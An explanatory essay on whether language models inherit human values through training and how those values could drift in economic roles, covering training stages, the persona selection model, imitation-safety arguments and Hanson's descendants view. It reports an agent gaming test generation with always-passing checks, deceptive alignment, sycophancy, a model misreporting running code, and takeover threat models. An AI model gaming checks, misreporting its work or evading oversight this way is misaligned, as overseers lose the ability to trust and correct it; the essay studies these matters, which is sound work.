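# Whether AI systems trained on human data inherit human values, and how those values could drift as the systems take economic roles

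## How models are trained on human data, and what inheriting a value would mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The chat assistants and software agents sold by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies all use these models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output comes close to some target. In the longest stage of training, the target is a huge body of text, most of which has traditionally come from people.

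Because AI systems are trained on human data, some writers expect them to take on what people care about, along with human opinions and habits of thought. Others reply that a program can reproduce what people write without having anything like their motives. The dispute matters more in practice as companies give these systems paid work. Which systems stay in use then depends partly on what is profitable, and that pressure could change values that came from human text. To judge either position, readers need to know what training causes a model to match and which of several different meanings of "inheriting a value" is intended.

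### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers split text into tokens (words or parts of words), feed the model the tokens so far, and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each step, called the prediction loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but doesn't reliably answer questions.

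The target at this stage comes from many people, though not from a fair sample. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented the making of six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Their sources include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, legal documents, proceedings of the European Parliament, patents, scientific papers and several very large crawls of the web. Automatic classifiers graded 6.75 trillion tokens of the web text for quality, and the team built training subsets from the higher grades. People whose writing the classifiers grade poorly therefore contribute less to the target.

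Four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens, and the team says about 10 trillion of these were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. In a later stage of the same kind of training, called mid-training, the team started with about 21 million changes that programmers had made to public code. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba then wrote the reasoning that the programmer might have followed before each change. The documents therefore combine human code with a model's guess at the programmer's reasoning, which matters for whether models inherit human ways of reasoning.

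Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer. The loss stays the same, but the text is now a set of chosen example answers. In the textbook account, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people write those answers, but current practice can be quite different. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version that reasons before it answers, they assembled over two million training examples, many of which repeat a prompt with a different answer. Some of the prompts came from real users, and most of the answers came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team also removed examples whose reasoning showed too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values". Filtering out political values makes sense only if a model can pick them up from another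 model's answers.

Preference training uses people's comparisons of answers. In the standard form, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the ranking. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The model therefore learns from people's judgements of answers rather than from samples of how they talk, and a rater can prefer an answer more patient than any she would write herself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes less compute, learns from pairs of ranked answers without a separate reward model.

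This stage can also happen without people judging the answers. To train their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a large Qwen model and each rejected answer from a Qwen model about one-fiftieth its size. They assumed the larger model would do better and had no person compare the two answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, developers who work on tasks with checkable answers often skip preference training altogether.

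In reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks, the model makes attempts and training shifts it toward those that score higher. For *Olmo 3*, a program scored each mathematical answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with a reference, test cases scored code, and another language model graded open-ended chat. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its largest model, for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, and then merged them. Because this training rewards outcomes, the model can learn to produce text unlike anything a person has written.

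Even so, some human influence remains. Developers choose the tasks, and earlier training supplies the behaviours that RL selects among by score, because RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*). But Ettinger and colleagues left out the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model and described its removal as common practice. Without that penalty, no term in the objective keeps the model close to the text it first learned from.

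Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, described above, is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. For the smallest K2 model, distillation from several teachers replaced the final round of SFT and was applied to the student's own attempts. Anything human in such a target reaches the student through at least one other model.

### What prediction copies

The arithmetic of the prediction loss settles one point about pretraining. Suppose that a corpus holds many answers to one moral question, that 70% of the writers answer "yes" and the rest "no", and that nothing in the surrounding text gives away which kind of writer is speaking. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

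L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.01 nats for each of the 70% who agree and 4.61 nats for each of the 30% who disagree, an average of 1.39. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has a lower average loss, 0.69.

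Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution the outcomes come from.

So pretraining copies a spread of views. Asked the same question many times, the model answers "yes" about seven times in ten and "no" the other three, rather than mildly favoring "yes" each time, and it may argue either side with full conviction. In the opinion paper *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) call the result a "mixture of personas" and point out that nothing in the process encourages a single "I".

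Suppose half of the writers come from a community where 90% answer "yes" and half from one where 50% do. The overall share is still 70%, but a model that can tell the communities apart from context lowers its average loss to 0.51 nats. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for working out who is writing and what views such a person would hold, whether those views are repellent or admirable.

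Evidence from real base models partly supports this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a form of calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) from the same loss, and reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before RL. The evidence on opinions is older. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after preference training, and found that the earlier versions' answers were closer to the human distributions. A check with shuffled labels indicated that some of this closeness came merely from their answers being more evenly spread.

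A training run also may not end at the lowest point of its loss. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree and trained three base models on answers mixed in known proportions. After SFT, the models leaned further toward the majority than the training data did. Counting only each model's top answer could produce this pattern, since a 70% lean would register as "yes", but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. Even imitation can therefore exaggerate a majority when the training data consists of a few hundred questions repeated in many rewordings. Training on reward has no balancing point at 0.7, because if "yes" earns a higher score than "no", the average score keeps rising as the model answers "yes" more often.

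### Four meanings of inheriting a value

Take honesty about one's own work as the value in question. People who say that a model has inherited it may mean any of these:

- The model *represents* the value: something in its internal workings tracks the difference between honest and dishonest reports, so that it can predict how an honest person would go on.
- It *can voice* the value: some prompt, such as a request to write as a scrupulous auditor, draws out text that defends honesty.
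- It *voices the value by default*: such text appears in ordinary use, across many wordings, when nobody has asked for a character.
- It *acts on the value when that is costly*: it reports honestly where a false report would finish the task sooner, earn a higher score or please the user more.

Pretraining on a broad corpus gives a model much of the ability to represent and express nearly any value that people write about, because predicting text well requires both. These abilities are weak grounds for trusting the model, since they let it write as an embezzler as well as an auditor.

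An episode in *K2-Horizon* shows that a model can voice a value without acting on it. The K2 Team needed coding tasks with automatic checks, and set an agent built on a large Qwen model to write them. A checking script that always reports success takes much less work to write than one that runs real tests, and in the early runs the agent often wrote scripts that always reported success. When the team added filters for the most common tricks, agents found ways around them. The team did not ask the model about the ethics of testing, but a model of this size can surely explain why a test that cannot fail is worthless, and can write in the voice of an engineer who would never submit one. It represented the value and could voice it, but did not act on it when honest work took more steps. The agent may not have understood the task's purpose or weighed honesty against effort at all, but even then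 honesty did not govern its choice.

Milder gaps between models' stated values and their actions also appear in controlled tests. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they favoured in a range of social and cultural settings, and found substantial differences. One model, for example, claimed to value loyalty but did not favour loyal actions in a religious context. The actions were generated descriptions, so choosing one had no consequences for the model. A model that fails this test is unlikely to do better when honesty or loyalty requires a sacrifice, though one that passes may still fail then.

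Surveys and experiments meant to measure values can easily pick up attitudes or cognitive style instead. A value is a stable disposition to rank outcomes or actions, and it shows in choices as well as words. An attitude is a stance toward a particular thing. Two people who both care about the poor can hold opposite attitudes to rent control because they disagree about its effects. Cognitive style is a way of reasoning, including typical shortcuts, biases and tolerance for risk. People with quite different values may share it; for example, a generous investor and a greedy one can both hold on to losing shares for too long. The "value preferences" described by Liu and colleagues are attitudes in this sense, since they consist of answers to survey questions. A model could therefore inherit much that is recognisably human, including opinions and fallacies, and still lack the dispositions people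 hope for when they speak of shared values.

### Where values can drift, and what counts as evidence

A model's values can change during training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through their later training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the stances they expressed. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed those stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express nearly the same values. Preference training could override the earlier stances when the answer pairs were constructed to differ more in the values they expressed.

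Changes can also accumulate across successive models when each learns from the previous model's outputs. Liu and colleagues found that student models took on a teacher's political or religious leaning even when the distillation text contained no opinion questions. A developer who checks only the subject matter of the training data can therefore miss that leaning.

The overall behavior of a population of models can drift even if no individual model changes. Suppose one model refuses 80% of shady deals, another refuses 20%, and each handles half the market. Together they refuse half of the shady deals. If customers move until the laxer model handles 90% of the business, the refusal rate falls to 26%, although neither model has been retrained. Tests of a single model cannot detect this selection effect.

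Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. Opinion surveys show which views models express by default, or can express when assigned a character. Psychological experiments mostly provide evidence about cognitive style. To learn whether a model will sacrifice something for a value, researchers have to build that tradeoff into an experiment, as some simulated markets do, or study the record of deployed systems, where the stakes are real but the causes are harder to isolate. None of these methods can establish inheritance alone, because inheritance is a claim about where a value came from. A model may refuse to lie because of what it learned from human writing, or because a developer rewarded refusals. Experiments that change the training text, or compare the same model before and after each training stage, can distinguish between these causes.

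## The argument that imitating people transmits their values

The case that AI systems take on human values from human text rests on four premises:

1. Human text carries human values, because people write down what they praise, regret, argue for and choose.
2. A model can't predict that text well without modelling those values.
3. A system built from such a model will act on the values by default.
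4. Later training leaves enough of the values in place.

If all four claims are true, the finished system cares about roughly what the writers of its training text cared about. Few people seriously dispute the claim about prediction. Most of the disagreement is about whether a system that models a value will also act on it.

### What the text carries and what prediction requires

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that a base model helped to write. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and David gives her a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To continue a story like this plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and of Linda's trust in David.

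Text also records people's mistakes. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong warned in 2022 that a system which learns from human behaviour may mistake human irrationality for human values and then pursue it. Suppose a man opens a gambling app every night at 2 a.m. He may value gambling, or he may want to stop and be unable to, and his behaviour alone fits both explanations. A system that wrongly concluded he values gambling would help him find games he likes more. The best reply is that people also write about their regrets and the habits they wish they could break, and a good predictor has to model those too. A system that only imitated people would also reproduce their lapses only to the degree that people have them. Reinforcement learning could make the harm much worse by optimising for the mistaken value.

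In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth described an optimistic scenario he called "alignment by default". He assumed that some concepts, such as that of a tree, summarise the world so efficiently that most capable learners will form them. If "what humans value" is such a concept, a model will form it just by learning to predict. Later training on imperfect human feedback can then make the system use this existing concept, so it may end up pursuing what people value. But "whatever the raters will approve of" fits the same feedback at least as well, and better wherever the raters make mistakes. Wentworth put the chance of the scenario working out at about 10%.

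Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI, objects to equating prediction with being human. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting internet text can take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. For example, some web page probably lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a perfect predictor, shown the product, would have to factor it. Since prediction is a different and harder task than being a person, Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if the resulting system thought as people do.

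One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes the training task from what people can do with the trained model. A user can run a predictor as a simulator of whoever is supposed to be writing by repeatedly drawing a token from its predictions and adding it to the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, at the level of description where an AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors of their next sensations. So the training task doesn't tell us what kind of mind, if any, it produces. That weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it gives no reason to expect a human-like mind. His point about the difficulty of prediction supports the premise that predictors model human values, because a better predictor needs a better model of the writers, but it weakens the inference from human-sounding output to human-like motives.

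### Cohen and Hutter on imitation and control

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind give the fullest argument for trusting imitation, though it concerns catastrophe rather than everyday conduct. They consider a very capable system that developers train only to act as a human would in each context. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had such control. A system that seized control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas training strongly favours behaviour that is indistinguishable from a human's. They conclude that anyone who expects such a system to cause extinction needs a careful argument, and they respond to six arguments for that view.

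Three of the six arguments posit a goal-seeking part inside the imitator that takes it over. Yudkowsky (2008) argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and that controlling humanity and its resources would serve that goal best. Cohen and Hutter answer that this inner part has only ever observed its decisions changing a computation. A model of the world in which its decisions do nothing else explains all its experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect the planet, so the part would have no reason to look for a way out of the computation.

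Yudkowsky later argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that a planner will discover how useful control is. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires human-like planning, which is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". Besides, a subroutine can work out a plan without carrying it out, such as by calculating which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured without sending any of them.

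The third argument adapts work by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) on deceptive alignment. An inner agent with its own goals might imitate people during training, so that training doesn't change its parameters, and pursue those goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator's data would lead such an agent to believe it has a future beyond the current computation. They also argue that the agent would be redundant during training, because another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the agent only approves the result. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument depends on the design of the network and isn't decisive.

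In the other arguments, the imitator settles on a wrong explanation of its data. Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data to slip in harmful errors at crucial moments. Such beings would have to choose our world from among those worth exploiting. Cohen and Hutter point out that it is simpler to suppose that a world is drawn from the same range without the beings. In a story by Gwern Branwen (2022), the imitator comes to believe that it is a superintelligence in a tale and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can write that a machine conquered the world but can't write a plan that would really do it, so an imitation of the author can't either.

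*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that favours simple explanations and imitates their decisions should learn something like their planning process, though probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the AI infers the same kind of planning without the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, noting that the errors might be harmless and that developers could choose models unable to plan in this way.

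Cohen and Hutter treat the worry as a claim that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". They reply that an explanation has to fit all the training data, and that people plainly don't pursue their projects by taking over the world first. Suppose that a limited planner and an unlimited one agree on all but one decision in 10,000, and that in those cases the limited planner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.99 and the unlimited one gives it 0.01. Each disagreement adds ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, to the unlimited planner's loss relative to the limited one's. The average difference is under 0.0005 nats per decision, but a million decisions contain about 100 disagreements, which together make the data e⁴⁶⁰ times more likely under the limited planner. A learner with enough capacity should find the difference. If the two planners agree on every decision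 in the training data, however, their losses are identical, and which one the learner adopts depends only on its preference for simplicity.

### Restraint or lack of opportunity

Human data has no examples of what people do when they are able to take control of all of humanity, because nobody has ever had the means. Conquerors have often taken as much of the world as they could hold, so the absence of a world dictator may reflect the difficulty of conquering the world more than anyone's restraint. If so, history gives little guidance on what a human-like system would do with abilities no human has had, such as working far faster than a person or running as thousands of coordinated copies.

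A defender can answer that most people don't seek even the power within their reach. Money and influence matter less to someone who already has plenty, and a comfortable person has little reason to gamble everything for more. A faithful imitator would share this disposition. It would also tend to gain power gradually, as people do, with other systems and people around to check it. This is plausible for the typical person, but some of the training text was written by ambitious people.

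The central question in the dispute is whether a system is safe because it is weak or because of what it values. Cohen and Hutter answer Branwen that an imitator can't produce a workable plan for conquest because people can't. That protection weakens if further training gives the system abilities beyond human ones. Their observation that few people would accept extinction is about motives. This argument is stronger because people's attachment to their families and friends is well documented, and confirming it doesn't require testing whether people could take over the world. But it rules out much less, since a system could share that attachment and still lie, steal or rule over people.

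Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation learners, which they contrast with agents trained by reinforcement learning "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning. Commercial assistants are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and Ettinger and colleagues left out even the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The argument therefore applies much better to a base model, or a model that has only imitated example answers, than to a finished assistant.

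### Knowing about kindness and being kind

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that models learn human concepts but deny that this helps much. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that human data makes love, friendship and kindness more salient to an AI. But they argue that a model can use facts about kindness to predict the next word without being steered towards kindness. They think a tangle of mechanisms left over from training steers the system, and that human concepts may become part of it in distorted forms. They cite AIs' apparent effort to keep psychotic people psychotic as a sign of such mechanisms. They also think that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target, and that a superintelligence that only just missed it would still be bad for people.

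*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, gives a reason to expect distortion. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template. The machinery for imagining someone else's experience wasn't fully separate from a person's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on somebody's toe. General goodwill grew out of this accident, and culture then extended it. They credit Christian universalism, for example, with a part in ending most slavery. An AI has no human-like brain to use as a template at the start of training, so it has to model people from the outside. It can predict that someone will wince without having any similar reaction itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think universal kindness is much more likely to arise in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI grown on synthetic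 problems and human text.

A trait that arose by historical accident can still be copied, though. The irregular verbs of English are such an accident, and language models use them correctly because the text contains them. A model that copies human kindness likewise doesn't have to repeat the evolution that produced it. The contingency of kindness is therefore a reason to doubt that intelligence alone will make a system kind, but a much weaker reason to doubt that imitating people will. Kindness is still harder to copy than a verb, because text contains the whole of an irregular verb but only the effects of a kind disposition, and different mechanisms can produce the same effects in every case that training covers.

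In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri expects the mechanism to matter less than the training data and procedure. He notes that reading about Ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chatbot will write about it than studying the network's parameters. He grants that even large base models are "pretty alien" and that machines differ from brains in speed and perhaps in how they learn. But he argues that only a small range of minds works well. For example, accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same detectors for curves. He argues that values are built out of concepts, so the pressures that make concepts converge should act on values too.

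Viteri illustrates this with octopuses that invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. To do so, they would have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and some way of agreeing on prices. These require cooperation on a huge scale, so he expects that the octopuses would have reasonably human values by then. The argument is weakest where it moves from cooperation to kindness. Viteri concedes that a civilisation devoted to paperclips could coordinate very well, and he leaves the argument for that step for later. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, with selection for good values arriving mostly too late to protect people. He ends up arguing for deliberate upbringing, in which alignment researchers act as good parents.

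Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that a model's training is nothing like a childhood. He argued that a child brings her own drives to her upbringing, whereas a rock raised in a loving family would just sit there. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a text predictor produces those words where people typically would. If developers gave it an internal hunger signal, training would teach it to ignore the signal as useless for prediction. Viteri answered that developers could supply what is missing through small interventions, such as making models depend on one another for information so that they benefit from communicating honestly. That answer abandons the comparison between pretraining and childhood, since it proposes a different kind of training. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes takes humans' innate social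 and moral drives as a possible starting point for design, but says that what code would produce good motives is an unsolved problem.

An AI system that imitates adults might not need a childhood of its own to acquire their values, because those adults have already had one. Whether imitation is enough depends on how the system behaves in situations unlike those it learned from.

### The character that post-training picks out

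Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe one way that imitating people could shape a model's behavior. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. They attribute beliefs, goals and values to this character rather than to the network, much as a reader can call a character in a novel ambitious without attributing ambition to the book.

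If they are right, the premise that a model acts by default on the values it has learned needs amending. A model trained only to predict text can produce either David or Linda, so some context or training step has to choose a character, and the system then acts on that character's values. The model inherits a repertoire of characters, and the developer has a large influence over which of them reach users.

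The best evidence comes from research on models' internal activity. Researchers can break this activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on features that are active when a model processes human writing that is sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Artificially strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant behave in the corresponding way. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it appears to represent helpful, professional types of people.

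These results partly answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because the representations a model uses to recognise a trait in people's writing also help produce that trait in its own behaviour. They don't show that the trait would survive when it is a disadvantage to the model. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case current methods would overestimate how much carries over.

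The behavioural evidence is more mixed. Anthropic's plain-language summary *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to converse and to respond warmly, so a friendly manner is weak evidence of inherited values. Slips that no developer would want are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

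Language models also learn from stories about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example in tales of AI takeover. Some traits that developers want in an AI, such as comfort with being switched off, are rare among human and fictional characters. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about better-behaved AI systems to the training data rather than relying on the existing text.

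In the comments on *The persona selection model*, a critic objected that its account could explain almost any result. The paper cites as supporting evidence that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other contexts. But careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so the account could have explained a harmless outcome just as well. One author replied that the code looked deliberately bad. He also pointed to a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, which the critic admitted was harder to explain away. The critic also asked for predictions made in advance, which is still a reasonable request.

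Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no aims of its own and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. They report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued as if the line came from a programmer's notebook file. The model still seemed to be predicting text outside a dialogue, which counts against a masked agent with steady goals.

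In the other observation, researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails), and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model showed no such preference across versions of the test. Post-training had therefore given the model a preference that affected even text in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues think neither observation settles the matter.

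The same uncertainty affects the premise that later training keeps enough of the inherited values. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to believe it: post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to satisfy the training objective than building a new agent from scratch. The evidence on the first point conflicts. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found small models that apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play without imitating people, since networks trained without any human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

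Marks and colleagues expect the argument from existing abilities to weaken as developers spend more on post-training. Their impression, which they don't support with further evidence, is that the account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. One commenter described how training for results might change the Assistant without replacing it with a different character. It might gradually stretch the Assistant's idea of honesty to allow convenient wording, or let task completion outrank honesty. The system would still call itself honest, so a questionnaire could easily miss the difference. The premise of the argument from existing abilities already looks doubtful for attitudes, because supervised fine-tuning strongly shaped models' stances in *Value Drifts*.

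### How human-like safe motives need to be

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if training leaves AI systems with strange motives, a superintelligence built this way would be fatal to humanity. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disagrees. He accepts that strange motives would be dangerous in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. But human-like motives with small flaws would be dangerous in such a system too, and he argues that developers shouldn't be aiming to build one. Systems with strange motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, an image classifier may sort ordinary photographs reliably even if it mistakes a slightly altered picture of a gorilla, which wouldn't fool a person, for a school bus.

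Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a much more capable system will face contexts far from its training. Heavy search makes this worse, because a system that looks through thousands of plans for the best one will tend to find odd cases where its idea of honesty differs from a person's. Carlsmith agrees that this is a serious worry. He is most optimistic about systems of intermediate capability, which he hopes can help people make later ones safe.

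Being human-like isn't enough to make an AI system safe either. Few people would trust any one person with unchecked power over everyone else. Marks and colleagues warn that a model simulating a human-like Assistant may also simulate the Assistant's resentment at menial work it never agreed to do. For an assistant with limited powers, reliably refusing to deceive or resist correction could matter more than closely copying human psychology.

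Carlsmith does think likeness to humans matters in one area, and argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* for systems that do philosophy as people do. People extend their values to unfamiliar cases partly by reflecting on those values, so a system that reflected differently could start with the same values and arrive at very different ones.

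## The argument that AI systems are descendants who fit human roles and then change

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, expects AI systems to inherit a great deal from people, because people build them to do human jobs, and then to change, because every generation does. Most people who work on AI safety would call it a failure if an AI system started with human values and ended up with very different ones. Hanson thinks descendants have always done this, and he denies that it is a special reason to fear AI.

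### Descent through culture

Hanson makes his argument most briefly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of later generations. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but he says most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People want AI systems that can deal with them and share their world, so they are giving the systems cultural traits such as laughter, friendship, markets, law and liberty. When AI systems help to build better ones, they will tend to pass those traits on. Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which student models picked up a teacher model's leanings, are an early example. Hanson concludes that AI systems carry our "genes" and are literally our descendants.

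Some critics said Hanson was stretching a metaphor by calling AI systems descendants. He replies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he is using a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. If a thing tends to cause similar things that have the same tendency, those later things are its descendants. By this definition, a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles forward has descendants until friction stops them. A novelist also has descendants if her book leads other authors to write similar ones. Because the definition is so broad, Hanson also lists what makes a descendant worth indulging. It should inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants, and be likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AI systems will do well on these criteria.

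The argument also needs a reason to think that AI systems will have human values rather than just act as if they do. Hanson gave one in a series of recorded conversations, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson argues that AI systems sell best when they act as if they share their customers' values, and that society makes children share its values in much the same way. Adults put children in situations where they have to act as if they hold the values, and eventually the children acquire them. He sees no reason the same method shouldn't work on AI systems.

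Hanson's favourite analogy is with space travel. Someone might want to stop anyone leaving Earth because people in space would one day outnumber and dominate those who stayed. Hanson thinks this is a mistake while nobody has left, since the future space people are everyone's descendants. He sees AI the same way, as minds like ours spreading into a larger space of possible minds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who debated him, answered that the worry would make some sense if the emigrants might give up music and art and then come back to rule. The analogy is reassuring only if the emigrants keep enough of what the people at home care about, and whether AI systems will do that is the point in dispute.

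### An old process made faster

The second half of the argument appears earlier, in Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Hanson quotes their warning about AI but replaces "machines" with "descendants" to show that the worry depends little on machines. Human capacities have grown throughout history, and the growth has sped up. Values have also changed faster whenever capacities have. Because lifespans haven't shrunk, old people now disagree more with the younger, more powerful people they live alongside.

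By Hanson's figures, the world economy once doubled about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. Over a 60-year life, the older rate adds about 4% to the economy, while a doubling every 20 years makes it eight times as large. Hanson told Mowshowitz that the economy could double every year and "we" would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever the dominant actors in the economy were. By then these might not be people, so his confidence that "we" would adapt gives little reassurance to anyone worried about people.

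In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson applies the pattern to AI. He argues that descendants have consistently changed their values, even when their elders disapproved, and have grown strong enough to win most conflicts with them. Elders have usually made great sacrifices for their descendants anyway. Hanson expects AI systems to change their priorities too, and to win conflicts with their human ancestors. To prevent this, he says, people would need "unprecedented powers over descendants". In 2012 he called those who seek such control "value totalitarians". He doubted their plan was feasible and feared the concentration of power it would require, but conceded that it deserved consideration.

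Hanson (2025) uses the same reasoning against Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He takes them to argue that you can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful enough to kill you. He objects that this proves too much, because it applies to any descendants whom training or selection has changed, including human ones. But this objection works only if human descendants can change as freely as AI systems can. He also doubts that people must exert all their influence at the start, since they may have a long time to watch how AI systems behave and reward the behavior people like. This second objection doesn't depend on the comparison with human descendants, and the long period is an advantage for as long as people control the rewards.

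### Cultural drift and AI cultures

Hanson worries about one kind of value change, which he calls cultural drift, in which a society's norms move away from those that would help it last. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told the podcast host Ivan that cultures stay adapted to their surroundings when there are many of them, when bad ones fail quickly, when the surroundings change slowly and when the cultures themselves change little. He thinks all four conditions have worsened since 1700.

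| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites increasingly share a single culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease finished off cultures that adopted harmful customs | Wealth, health and peace keep nearly all cultures alive |
| Change in surroundings | The economy doubled in about a thousand years | The economy doubles in under twenty years |
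| Change from within | People tried to do things as their parents had | Reformers and youth movements try to change culture |

If a village in 1700 had taken up a marriage custom that left it with few children, it would have shrunk, its neighbours would have absorbed it, and the custom would have disappeared. If nearly the whole world takes up such a custom, few neighbours are left to absorb those who follow it. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a symptom of this problem. The main remaining selection works through fertility and is slow. The Amish, an insular religious group, number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. At that rate they would reach about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson expects groups like this to inherit the world eventually, and regrets that they don't value open intellectual inquiry, the part of present-day culture he values most.

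A reader of *AI is Acceleration* objected that if "adaptive" means good at spreading, then the peasant cultures weren't adaptive, because they lost to modern culture. Hanson would answer that modern culture won't last either, but that forecast depends on present birth rates continuing for centuries.

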